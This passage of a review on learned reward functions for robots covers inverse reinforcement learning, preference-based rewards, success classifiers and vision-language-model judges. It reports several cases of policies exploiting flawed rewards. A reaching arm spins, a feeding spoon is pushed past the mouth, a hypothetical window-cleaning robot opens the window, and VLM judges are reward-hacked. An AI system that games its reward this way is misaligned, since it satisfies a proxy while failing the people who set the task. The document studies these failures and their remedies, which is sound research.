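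Further training on a learned reward can also make a policy worse. In one variant of the test, none of the targets in the 25-centimetre cube had been used in training. The policy from adversarial IRL reached 74% of these targets without further training. After further training on the reward that method learned, it reached 5%, although a new policy trained on the same reward reached almost all of them.

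The number of demonstrations made little difference. In the largest cube, BC-IRL succeeded 69% of the time with five demonstrations and 76% with 100, while adversarial IRL succeeded 42% and 38% of the time. All the demonstrated targets lay in the same small cube, so more demonstrations gave little new information about the space outside it.

BC-IRL also did better on a second task, which used a three-fingered robot and one demonstration. Its final distance from the new goals was about 0.006 on the study's measure, compared with 0.012 for adversarial IRL. But the distances in the original setting were 0.002 and 0.007, so both methods got worse by a similar amount. BC-IRL's lead on this task comes mostly from learning the original task better.

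### Why a new starting position causes trouble

In theory, transfer to new starting states is trivial, because the theorem assumes that the method knows what the demonstrator would do in every state. But four recordings from the corners of a plane don't show what the demonstrator would do on the left or right side. The demonstrator might want to be at the centre or to stay on the diagonals, and the recordings are consistent with both.

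Maximum-entropy fitting even favours the second explanation. If the reward depends only on the distance to the goal, a slightly curved path earns almost as much reward as a straight one, so the model assigns some probability to each. If the reward is high only along the diagonals, curved paths become less likely and the four recorded ones more likely. The second reward therefore fits this small sample better, and a flexible network will learn it. Computing the sum over all paths exactly doesn't remove this bias. With demonstrations from many starting points, the recorded paths would no longer be concentrated on the diagonals.

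The network is another source of error, because it has to extend the reward to states outside its training data. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) isolates this problem by training a network directly on the true reward for each step that an expert took in a simple grid world, rather than inferring the reward from behaviour. The network's predictions closely matched the true reward on the expert's steps, but an analysis of which parts of the image influenced them suggested that it had learned a different rule. In a modified world, that rule would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of zero.

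Theorems about optimal policies also ignore how hard it is to find one. A reward with the right optimal policy can still be useless if the robot would need too many attempts to find that policy, as in adversarial IRL's first 5 million steps on the plane. The robot also explores little while the algorithm learns the reward, because it mostly stays near its starting positions in training.

### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

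On the plane, the policy that guided cost learning trained along with its reward ended exactly on the goal. But a new policy trained on the finished reward scored 2.07, even though the goal, starts and dynamics were unchanged. Finn and colleagues had seen the same pattern when their robot poured almonds.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this a *relearning failure*. They studied it with rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations. A policy called the *sampler* produces short stretches of behaviour, and a simulated judge marks the better of two stretches. The algorithm fits a reward to these judgements, trains the sampler on it and repeats. At the end, the researchers freeze the reward, train a *relearner* on it from scratch and score both policies with the true reward.

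On the running robot Half-Cheetah, the researchers varied how much the sampler was trained between rounds, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. More training made the sampler better and the relearner worse. They ran reward learning ten times for each amount of training and trained five relearners on each reward, so this result is based on much more data than the BC-IRL results.

The probable explanation is that the judge mostly compared one good run with another, because a sampler that practises a lot soon runs well. These comparisons teach the reward model to tell good running from slightly better running, but contain little information about the states between falling over and running, which the sampler has already got past. A relearner starts with random movements, so it needs a useful reward in those states before it can reach any others. It therefore begins outside the reward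 model's training distribution, even with the same robot in the same environment.

A second experiment examined a more dangerous error, in which the reward is too high. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward by staying in one of them. The sampler stayed there too, so the data contained little about the other room. Individual reward networks sometimes gave cells in that other room a higher reward than any cell the data covered well. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

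Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this grid, and every relearner trained on the average did at least as well as its sampler. The networks had trained on different random samples of the comparisons, so they seldom made the same mistake. Suppose the best real state is worth 10, and one network gives a cell in the wrong room 15 while the other four give it 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 5, so the relearner gets more reward in the best real state. Averaging helps less when all the networks make the same mistake, for instance because they all receive a spotless image when a window is open.

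More practice for the sampler did not harm the relearner in another, smaller grid, and McKinney and colleagues caution that their remedies may not work on larger problems. The result is more worrying for IRL, because preferences include direct comparisons between good and bad behaviour, whereas demonstrations contain only good behaviour and the algorithm has to assume that the robot's other attempts are bad. With either method, a good policy at the end of reward learning is not evidence of a good reward, so researchers who plan to reuse a reward should first check that it can train a new policy in the original setting.

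### Low rewards away from the demonstrations

A learned reward will inevitably be applied to some unfamiliar states, and designers can decide in advance how it scores them. The simplest choice is a low score. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) does this for *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings without any new attempts.

Their reward measures how typical a state and action are of the demonstrator. For each pair, a network predicts the features of everything the demonstrator goes on to do, with later steps discounted:

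M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ × the expected value of M(s′, a′).

Here φ(s, a) is a list of features, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action in the recording. The reward is the length of the vector M(s, a), which is roughly the number of times the demonstrator visits the state-action pair (s, a).

A network trained only on demonstrations could also give high rewards to states and actions unlike those in the demonstrations. To prevent this, the algorithm adds random noise to the recorded states and actions, and trains the network to give each altered pair a fraction of the original reward. The fraction is exp(−distance/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the reward falls. With σ = 1, a pair at a distance of 0.5 from the original gets 61% of the reward, and one at a distance of 2 gets 14%. When the researchers added noise to whole recordings, the total reward fell steeply for a network trained this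 way, but barely changed for one trained without the altered pairs.

Azad and colleagues compared policies trained on this reward with policies trained on the true one, using a scale where 100 matches the expert. On four tasks with a simulated hand, such as hammering a nail, one of their two offline algorithms averaged 104 with the learned reward and 85 with the true reward, while cloning averaged 97. The learned reward probably did better than the true one because these recordings show expert behaviour, so staying close to them works well. It also helped on harder manipulation tasks, such as turning a tap, where it scored 52 and cloning scored 20. For each training run, though, the researchers kept the version of the policy that did best when tested in the simulator, which a team without access to the simulator couldn't do.

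The noise covers only behaviour close to the demonstrations. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still give high rewards to behaviour very different from the expert's, and say this makes it better suited to offline training. A robot that explores freely could find such behaviour. Where the low rewards do apply, they give a robot in unfamiliar territory little indication of which way to go, much like the areas between the arms of the X.

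### Guidance back to familiar states

A reward can instead lead the robot back. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) proposes MPG, a method for tasks with only a few demonstrations but many recordings of related tasks. One of its two parts is a discriminator, which takes a demonstration of a task, a state and an action, and estimates whether an expert at that task would have produced that state and action. The discriminator trains on all the tasks, so it can learn from the related ones how experts behave when the objects or the layout vary.

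The second part estimates how many steps the robot is from the nearest expert state. The algorithm trains a network p to give values as high as possible to the states the robot visits, under two constraints. Expert states must have the value 0, and a state can be at most one step's cost, ζ, further away than the state that follows it:

p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ.

If the robot once got from some state to an expert state in three steps, these constraints cap its value at 3ζ. A shorter route found later lowers the cap. Pushing every value up to its cap therefore gives the length of the shortest known route. The full reward is

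R = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)],

where d is the discriminator's estimate and λ is a weight. A step towards the expert states earns λζ and a step away loses the same amount, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth. The second term is almost a form of potential shaping, with −λp as the potential, so the discriminator still determines what counts as good behaviour.

In simulated mazes, block stacking and manipulation tasks with varied objects, table layouts and starting poses, MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. That was 24.7 percentage points higher than the best of nine other methods on each task. The result supports combining related tasks with guidance, but it doesn't show that the finished reward would transfer, because MPG keeps updating both parts of the reward while it trains the policy in the target setting. It can therefore correct errors that would remain in a frozen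 reward.

The guidance also depends on the discriminator, because MPG treats a state the robot reaches as an expert state if the discriminator is confident enough about it. If the discriminator wrongly classifies an open window as an expert state, the second part of the reward will lead the robot to the window from further away.

### Checking before paying

In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model first divides 30 expert videos of a task into stages. The algorithm uses these stage labels to train one network to recognise the current stage and another to estimate progress within it. If the task has K stages, numbered from 0, the reward for being a fraction p of the way through stage k is (k + p)/K.

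For example, putting a mug on a shelf might have four stages: approach, grasp, move and release. Halfway through the move, the reward is 2/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. If the camera image looks too different from the demonstrations, the method resets the stage to 0. It also uses a separate measure of unfamiliarity to shift the progress estimate towards that of the most similar expert recording, and sets the estimate to zero when the difference is too large.

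Such general tests can miss a failed grasp, because a gripper that closes just beside the mug and then moves to the shelf looks almost like a successful attempt. For tasks that involve grasping, Yang and colleagues therefore train another network to detect whether the gripper has a firm hold. Until it detects one, the robot can't advance past the grasping stage, which limits its reward in this example to 0.5.

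The researchers trained policies from scratch on 14 simulated manipulation tasks. The method learned faster and succeeded more often than several baselines, and on some of the harder tasks it matched or surpassed hand-written rewards. But the simulator also detected when the robot had completed the task and gave it the full reward of 1, so the learned part of the reward only had to guide the robot towards completion. A robot in a kitchen would need another way to detect success.

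The grasp check works because the designers knew that false grasps were a likely problem. To stop a window-cleaning robot from opening the window, someone would have to think of that failure and add a check for it. The general tests for unfamiliar states don't require anyone to predict specific failures, but they treat every unfamiliar state as bad.

A reward that fell with distance from the demonstrations would have discouraged the ant with two disabled legs from crawling, its best remaining gait, because crawling looked unlike anything in them. MPG's guidance would have drawn the ant towards a way of running it could no longer perform. The state-only reward from adversarial IRL worked better because it scored where the ant went without requiring it to move like the demonstrator.

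## Tests with unfamiliar objects, layouts and camera views

Most of the rewards that failed in the simulated tests lacked information about the states a new policy reached. A learned reward can also fail because it relies on a feature that accompanied success in the demonstrations but wasn't what the person cared about.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a tabletop example. A person wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every training scene contains a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always chooses the large red one. Suppose a reward model gives s points for being large and c points for being red. Only the sum s + c affects how well the model fits these choices. If s and c are both 0.5, the model predicts every training choice correctly but scores a large blue box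 and a small red box equally. If it gives points only for colour, the arm picks up the small red box instead of the large blue one. More examples of the same choice wouldn't help, as with the carpet.

### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made an early systematic study of this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Like McKinney and colleagues, they used a simulated judge's preferences instead of demonstrations. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons, tested it on comparisons between new attempts at the task, and then used it as the reward for reinforcement learning.

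| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Policy success with the learned reward | Policy success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these bad policies above the good ones, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data, so the network gave a little extra reward for speed. The arm spun so fast that this small error outweighed the rest of the learned reward.

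In the feeding task, the spoon stayed in front of the patient's face in nearly all the training attempts. If d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, a reward of −|d| is correct, but −d ranks attempts in the same order as long as the spoon stays in front. Once the spoon passes the mouth, d is negative and −d keeps rising. The network learned something like −d, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

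Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. The policy improved sharply only when the researchers added an input showing whether the robot had scratched the itch.

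Reward models with high accuracy on new comparisons could still lead to poor policies, because those comparisons contained the same correlations as the training data. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Rewards learned from demonstrations, which rarely include failures, are probably at least as vulnerable to this problem.

### Asking people what matters

One remedy, proposed by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, is to ask people to add a short explanation to each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". The reward model then learns to account for the choice using only the part of its internal representation that matches the explanation. After a change such as swapped colours, the model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

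*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with instructions. A person guides a robot arm carrying a mug and says, for example, "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. Training penalises the reward network if changing any of the other numbers changes its output. An earlier method that also used instructions needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

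The language model did not always choose the relevant numbers correctly. In a test with demonstrations from a physical arm, the researchers used each reward to pick the best of a set of recorded movements. The new method's picks had 45% less regret than the earlier method's, and 59% less when the researchers supplied the correct choices.

People can also correct a robot by rearranging the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a cup next to a laptop and wanted the robot to avoid only the laptop. Corrections that pulled the arm away from the laptop also pulled it away from the cup, and none of their models learned which object mattered. When they instead moved the laptop and left the robot's motion unchanged, one model learned the right preference. The study was small, and the researchers produced all the corrections themselves.

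A robot might also look for gaps in its own data. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people control the features they care about. It therefore treats features that vary widely between demonstrations as uncertain, and the robot asks for demonstrations that address them. This rule could miss the problem with the boxes, because the chosen box was red every time.

### Matching new objects to old ones

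Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the learned reward alone and change the description of the scene that it receives. In their main example, a person shows a robot how to pack for an art class by putting a paintbrush in a bag. Later the table holds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber, none of which the reward has encountered. GIFT uses the language model GPT-4o to relate them to the paintbrush:

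1. The language model receives the demonstrations together with movements that the person did not prefer, such as a planner's shortest path through the same scene. It proposes purposes that would explain the difference, such as "pack art supplies".
2. It turns the purpose into a question for sorting objects, such as whether something is an art supply.
3. It matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or labels it a distractor. The clay becomes a paintbrush, and the toothbrush becomes a distractor. The researchers repeat this ten times and keep the most common answer.
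4. The original reward scores the robot's movement as if the clay were a paintbrush.

The four simulated tasks were placing a mug while keeping liquids away from water-sensitive objects, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. The backpack was for either art supplies or reading material, and the drawer for either valuables or electronics. Test objects were different from training objects. (The paper's summary mentions more than 50 unseen objects, but its description of the experiments divides a set of that size between training and testing.)

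Amin and colleagues compared GIFT with matching by appearance, matching by the wording of object descriptions, and the same language model without the inferred purpose. They measured how often each method's reward gave the better of two movements a higher score. GIFT did best on every task, beating the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer and by 7% on the mug and spill. Matching by appearance or wording confused toothbrushes and broomsticks with paintbrushes, and adjusting the similarity threshold reduced one kind of error but increased another. Without the purpose, the language model classified too many relevant objects as distractors.

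In trials on a physical arm, GIFT only had to choose among four movements, each with a different object. It selected the clay for the art bag and an iPhone for the valuables drawer. The researchers didn't run reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward. This matters because the rewards studied by Tien and colleagues also ranked recorded attempts well, and their errors became serious only when a policy optimised them.

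The team also proves an error bound for the matching:

|R(matched movement) − R(original movement)| ≤ L × Σ (1 − K),

where K is the similarity between each new state and its match, from 0 to 1, and L limits how fast the reward can change with similarity. But R here is the learned reward. The bound therefore compares GIFT's score with the score that the learned reward would have given the clay directly, which is the unreliable number GIFT is meant to replace. It doesn't limit the error relative to what the person wants.

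### A reward written as a program

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes appearance from the reward's input. For each type of task, an engineer or a detection model marks the important objects, such as the gripper and a box lid, in one image. A pretrained vision model finds these objects at the start of each new attempt, and another model tracks points on them in three dimensions. The reward uses only the positions of these points in coordinates centred on the objects, so a new colour or camera angle should make little difference.

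The method, FLORA, then searches for a short program that turns these positions into a measure of progress. It needs five demonstrations and no practice by the robot. A language model writes several candidate programs, each with its own stages and rules. An optimiser then uses three of the demonstrations to tune each program's constants, such as distance thresholds. A program scores well if it identifies the current stage, its progress estimate rises over time, and it gives a negative reward to few steps in a demonstration. The language model is given the best programs, their scores and graphs of their output, then writes improved versions. The other two demonstrations help reveal programs that fit only the first three. The search takes one to eight hours per task.

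The robot's main reward is a separate signal, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The program only supplies the potential function used in potential shaping, so errors in it can slow learning but shouldn't change which policy is best. FLORA also gives credit for milestones. With four milestones, a robot that gets 60% of the way and then drops the object keeps credit for two. Xu and colleagues treat the highest milestone reached so far as part of the state, which makes this credit a form of potential shaping too. The best action doesn't depend on the milestone because success doesn't depend on it.

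This guarantee has two limits. First, it preserves the best policy for the success signal, which on a physical robot often comes from a classifier. If the classifier labels a closed box as open, shaping does not correct the error. Second, the shaping terms cancel completely only in a task that never ends. After N steps, the total still includes γᴺ times the milestone credit. This remainder distinguishes a dropped object from one the robot never grasped, and the theorem does not cover it.

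Policies trained with FLORA succeeded 96% of the time on four simple tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark. On four harder tasks they succeeded 42% of the time, nearly twice the rate of the best alternative. A second test scored how closely each reward's ranking of successful, partly successful and random attempts matched the simulator's, with 1 being a perfect match. In the original conditions, FLORA scored 0.80 and ReWiND, a reward model trained on robot videos, scored 0.53. FLORA and ReWiND scored 0.57 and 0.40 after a 40-centimetre shift in starting positions, 0.67 and 0.41 after a 30-degree camera rotation, and 0.53 and 0.45 with objects of a different colour and size. FLORA stayed ahead, but its score fell further than ReWiND's in all three cases, and its lead was only 0.08 with the changed objects.

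The physical tests used a Franka arm and three tasks. After 20 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg. ReWiND needed up to 40 minutes to reach the same result. Unscrewing a light bulb was harder, with 9 successes in 20 attempts after an hour, but the alternatives never succeeded. The team then reused the box-opening reward unchanged to train a policy for 30 minutes in each of five new settings. The table shows successes out of 20.

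| Change to the box task | FLORA | ReWiND | Success signal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position shifted by 5 × 5 cm | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Position shifted by 10 × 10 cm | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45° | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| First new box | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Second new box | 17 | 0 | 0 |

This is much stronger evidence than a ranking test provides, because policies had to optimise the reward on a real arm. However, it covers only one task, and both new boxes had the same hinge mechanism as the original.

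The researchers consider the symbolic program the decisive reason for FLORA's robustness, but their own comparison only weakly supports this. When they replaced the program with a neural network that received the same tracked points, the ranking score fell from 0.80 to 0.60 in the original conditions, but only from 0.57 to 0.52 at new positions. Removing the object-centred coordinates lowered the score at new positions to 0.47. The program seems to help mainly with recognising failures, while the choice of input seems to matter more when objects move.

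The five demonstrations also have to be varied. On a lever-pulling task, demonstrations from the full range of positions gave a ranking score of 0.92 at new positions, compared with 0.17 when they came from an eighth of the range. Both sets scored about the same in the original conditions, so testing only in those conditions would not have revealed the difference.

Reward models that use camera images directly can also be given the camera's position and angle. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this with a large pretrained reward model in *AnyviewMeter*. On one simulated task, it reduced the error in estimated progress by about 21% for cameras with an unfamiliar field of view. The gain was just as large for familiar viewing directions, so it wasn't specific to new views. They haven't yet trained a policy on this reward.

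### Rewards from touch

A grasp feels much the same wherever the object lies on the table. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns a reward from touch sensors on a gripper's two fingers, which record how their surfaces deform. A network takes data from up to 16 moments in the attempt so far and estimates what fraction of the task is complete.

The network trains on recordings of successful attempts, failed attempts, and successful attempts played partly in reverse. At step t of a successful attempt lasting T steps, the target is t/T. For a failed attempt, it is always 0. If a 100-step recording plays forward for 60 steps and then backwards for 20, the target at the end is 0.4. This trains the network to lower its estimate when the robot undoes some of its progress.

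For each task, all the training data came from one object position, and the researchers trained policies at other positions. In simulation, adding the touch reward raised success at threading a nut from 34% to 56%. A reward trained on placing a box also helped a robot learn to place a can. On a physical arm, success at picking up a cube rose from 37% to 97%. Success at picking up a peg rose by 45 percentage points, but success at inserting it rose by only 10.

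A ReWiND model trained on images from a single camera position failed at new positions. Even when the model was trained on several positions, the gap between its scores for successful and failed attempts shrank from 0.5 to 0.1 at unfamiliar ones. Camera images are still useful for guiding the arm to an object before contact. Policies learned faster with both rewards.

The touch reward supplements a task reward. In simulation, the task reward consisted of hand-written rewards for reaching, lifting, carrying and placing. On the physical arm, a person labelled which attempts had succeeded. Wu and colleagues add the progress estimate itself at every step, without potential shaping, so a robot could collect more reward by staying close to completion than by finishing, as the "forever" wiping policy did.

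### What each method takes for granted

GIFT, FLORA and TaRL all transfer better because their rewards ignore certain differences between scenes. Which differences they ignore depends on the methods' designers or on a pretrained model.

| Method | Supplied by people | Borrowed from pretrained models | What would still break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT | Names of objects and measurements such as distances | Judgements about purposes and categories | A wrong purpose, or objects with missing or wrong names |
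| FLORA | Objects to track and a success signal | Object matching, point tracking, stage labels and the program | Hidden objects, narrow demonstrations, or a different order of steps |
| TaRL | Touch sensors, failed attempts and a basic task reward | None | A task with different contacts, or an error that cannot be felt |

FLORA also has trouble with tasks in which the robot must sometimes undo progress. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it out slightly before trying again. The shaping penalises that step, which may make learning much slower.

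Ignoring a difference is harmful when a person cares about it. If someone wants only dry materials in the art bag, GIFT may still pack wet clay, because clay counts as an art supply. TaRL divides each sequence of touch readings by its largest value, so a grip that deforms the sensors twice as much throughout gets the same reward. This helps with objects of different stiffness, but a window-cleaning robot with this reward could press hard enough to crack the glass. An open window looks spotless to a camera, but touch could reveal that it is open because the cloth would meet no resistance.

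## Rewards defined by the goal instead of the demonstrated path

A *goal-based reward* scores only the outcome and leaves a learner or planner to find the path. This suits tasks such as window cleaning, where people rarely care whether the cloth moves across the glass or down it. An engineer can define the outcome with a photograph, a classifier trained on examples of success, or a vision-language model (VLM) that judges from a video whether the robot has completed an instruction. Nobody has to steer the arm through the whole task, and the reward doesn't depend on the route a demonstrator took.

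### Distance to a goal image

Comparing a camera image with a goal image pixel by pixel works badly, because the difference mostly reflects where the robot's own arm is. Current methods instead compare *representations*, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from each image. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), another network predicts how a sequence of arm movements a₁, …, a_T would change the representation. A planner samples many sequences and looks for the one that minimises

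‖predicted representation after a₁, …, a_T − representation of the goal image‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The robot carries out the first movement, and the planner starts again from the new camera image.

The prediction network learned from less than 62 hours of video of a Franka arm, without rewards or task labels. In all three reaching tests, run in two laboratories not shown in the video, it moved Franka arms to within 4 centimetres of the position in a goal photograph.

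Reaching is an easy case because nothing blocks the way. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar planner on a simulated point that had to pass through a doorway into another room. It succeeded 91% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, but 27% at 75 steps. The distance between representations was reliable near the goal. Further away, some places had representations misleadingly close to the goal's, and the point got stuck in such a place in every failed run.

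The representations did contain the point's position, so the problem was how the planner compared them. It used the straight-line distance between representations, which is a poor guide to how far the point has to travel. Replacing this with the length of the shortest chain of similar images from the training data raised success at 75 steps to 95%.

A plain distance also counts all differences between images equally, whether or not they matter for the task. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, replaced it with an estimate of how likely the movements are to produce the goal image. A physical arm completed 85 of 100 trials with this estimate, compared with 60 with the distance. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a representation organised by object raised planning success from 35.2% to 86.1%. Changing only the prediction network raised it to 58.3%, so the representation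 probably wasn't responsible for the whole gain.

A better measure of distance to a goal doesn't help when a task has several acceptable outcomes. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of putting a book on a shelf with several empty slots, where a goal photograph would commit the robot to one slot even when another is closer. *GORDON* (2026) averages the representations of the final images from several demonstrations, but a state can be close to that average and still not count as success.

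### Success classifiers and their loopholes

A success classifier learns from images labelled as successes or failures and estimates p(success | s), the probability that state s shows a finished task. The reward is often log p(success | s), or 1 when the probability passes a threshold. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steers the robot through the task and presses a button when it is complete. Images from those moments are labelled as successes and the rest as failures. *PAKT* (2026) uses a similar method, with a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks and a threshold of 0.85.

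These classifiers make a fair number of mistakes. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) reports an error rate of about 15% for a folded-sock classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and roughly 700 hand-labelled attempts. A classifier in *GroundedDream* (2026) classified 468 of 500 simulated attempts correctly, but 24 of its 32 errors were failures labelled as successes, which are the errors a policy can exploit.

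Suppose a classifier learns to recognise a clean window from 80 photographs of clean windows and 1,000 of dirty ones, taken while the robot's arm moved at random. The arm never opened the window, so no photograph labelled as a failure shows an open one. The classifier only had to distinguish clean glass from dirty glass, and it gives an open window a success probability of 0.95. The reward is the log of this probability, so an open window earns ln 0.95 = −0.05 per step, while a dirty pane with a probability of 0.05 earns −3. Opening the window takes two seconds and wiping it takes a minute, so the robot is likely to learn to open it first.

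Singh and colleagues point out that only failure examples covering the entire state space would rule out a policy exploiting loopholes in the classifier. In their experiments on a physical arm, policies trained with a fixed classifier failed in every trial of all three tasks. These failures alone don't prove that the policies exploited loopholes, because the robot would also have had nothing to learn from if the classifier gave nearly the same low score everywhere.

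### Using the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called VICE in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. The user supplies examples of success, and the algorithm treats every state the current policy reaches as a failure. It retrains the classifier on both sets, improves the policy a little and repeats.

As in guided cost learning, open windows lose their reward once the policy starts opening them. The policy's genuine successes also enter the failure set, but they appear among the user's examples too. Suppose the two sets are the same size, and a fifth of the policy's states are clean closed windows while the rest are open ones. The best possible classifier then gives a clean closed window a probability of 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83 and an open window a probability of 0. Even if the policy always succeeds, a clean closed window still gets 0.5. VICE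 uses the same discriminator formula as adversarial IRL, which corrects for how often the policy takes each action.

VICE generalises maximum-entropy IRL. In VICE's framework, IRL assumes that a desired event happens at every step of a demonstration, so it needs the whole path. VICE can instead assume that the event happens at least once, or at a particular time, so examples of the outcome are enough.

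In simulation, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. It finished 2.71 metres from the goal with a fixed classifier, 1.61 metres with a reward of 1 for being at the goal, and 0.64 metres with VICE. VICE probably did better than the reward for being at the goal because the robot seldom reached the goal by chance, whereas VICE's reward rose gradually on the way. But VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 examples of success per task, each with the action taken at that moment, which a photograph doesn't show.

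Singh and colleagues adapted VICE to a physical arm. Their version reuses data from old attempts and fills in the missing actions by sampling them from the current policy. It also regularly shows the user the new image with the highest estimated probability of success and asks whether the task is complete. This worked better than asking about the images the classifier was least sure of, because the aim is to find false successes, which have high estimated probabilities.

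Each task started with 80 photographs of successful outcomes. The robot then practised for 90 minutes to four hours, and the user answered 25 to 75 questions. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
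| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The differences are large enough to be convincing despite the small number of trials. But the classifier kept learning while the policy trained, and the tests used the same tasks. The results show that the method can train a policy, but not that the finished classifier would work in another room.

### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM needs no training examples for the task, but its judgements can be too generous. *VLAW* (2026) found that a VLM giving yes-or-no answers labelled too many failures as successes, so the researchers accepted a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared success as judged by VLMs with true success, and found that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 failed mainly through reward hacking.

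Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, show this in a simulated task where a robot arm has to put a nut on a peg. Their VLM judged images of the attempt at every step. The robot collected more reward as training went on but never completed the task. When tested on clips from demonstrations, the VLM rewarded 5.3% of those that ended before the nut was in place and only 0.6% of those that showed the finished assembly.

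Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and uses demonstrations to rewrite its instructions before the policy starts training:

1. It cuts three to ten demonstrations into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different moments. A label records whether the task is complete at the end of each clip.
2. A second VLM receives the current instruction, its error rates and some misjudged clips, and writes a new instruction.
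3. The original VLM judges the clips again. The new instruction replaces the old one if it gets a higher score, which is the share of unfinished clips rejected plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips accepted.

The search runs for 100 rounds. An instruction that rejects every clip already scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, and once the search reaches such an instruction it rarely finds a better one, so the researchers run the search from ten starting points and keep the best result. For the nut, the final instruction accepted none of the unfinished clips and 14.9% of the finished ones. The robot therefore gets no reward most of the times it finishes the task, but it is no longer rewarded for the unfinished states in the demonstrations.

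Demo2Reward raised policy success by up to 40% across four simulated tasks. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction. This was similar to the success of a policy trained with a hand-written success test, which checked only whether the gripper was within a few centimetres of a target position.

All the unfinished clips come from demonstrations that went on to succeed, so the search has no examples of unexpected failures, such as a robot opening the window. It can also pick up accidental features of the demonstrations. Two of the three instructions it found for closing a box required the box to be off the table, which was not part of the task. Policies trained with the three instructions performed similarly in the tests, but the extra condition could matter elsewhere.

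### When success and failure rise together

A robot's success rate can rise even when its reward is flawed. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using success scores from Robometer, a reward model for robot videos. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

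The earlier formula for a policy penalised for leaving its reference policy explains why both successes and wrong-drawer failures became more common. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Before training, Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, compared with 0.32 over all attempts, because most attempts achieved little.

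An engineer can check for this by scoring a few hundred attempts from the untrained policy. The check gave the right answer in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. They also ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion. The check works only if someone has already thought of the wrong drawer as a separate kind of failure.

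### Order and prohibitions

A photograph of a clean window looks the same whether or not the robot rinsed the cloth before wiping. If the order matters, the specification has to cover the path as well as the final state. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) infers such requirements as logical formulas, which a path either satisfies or violates.

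The paper's example is a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot already has a rule to reach a yellow charging tile and never touch red lava. A person wants to add the rule that if the robot steps in blue water, it must dry off on a brown tile before charging. The person gives five demonstrations, and the algorithm searches 930 candidate formulas built from the colours and operators such as "at every step so far", "at some step so far" and "since".

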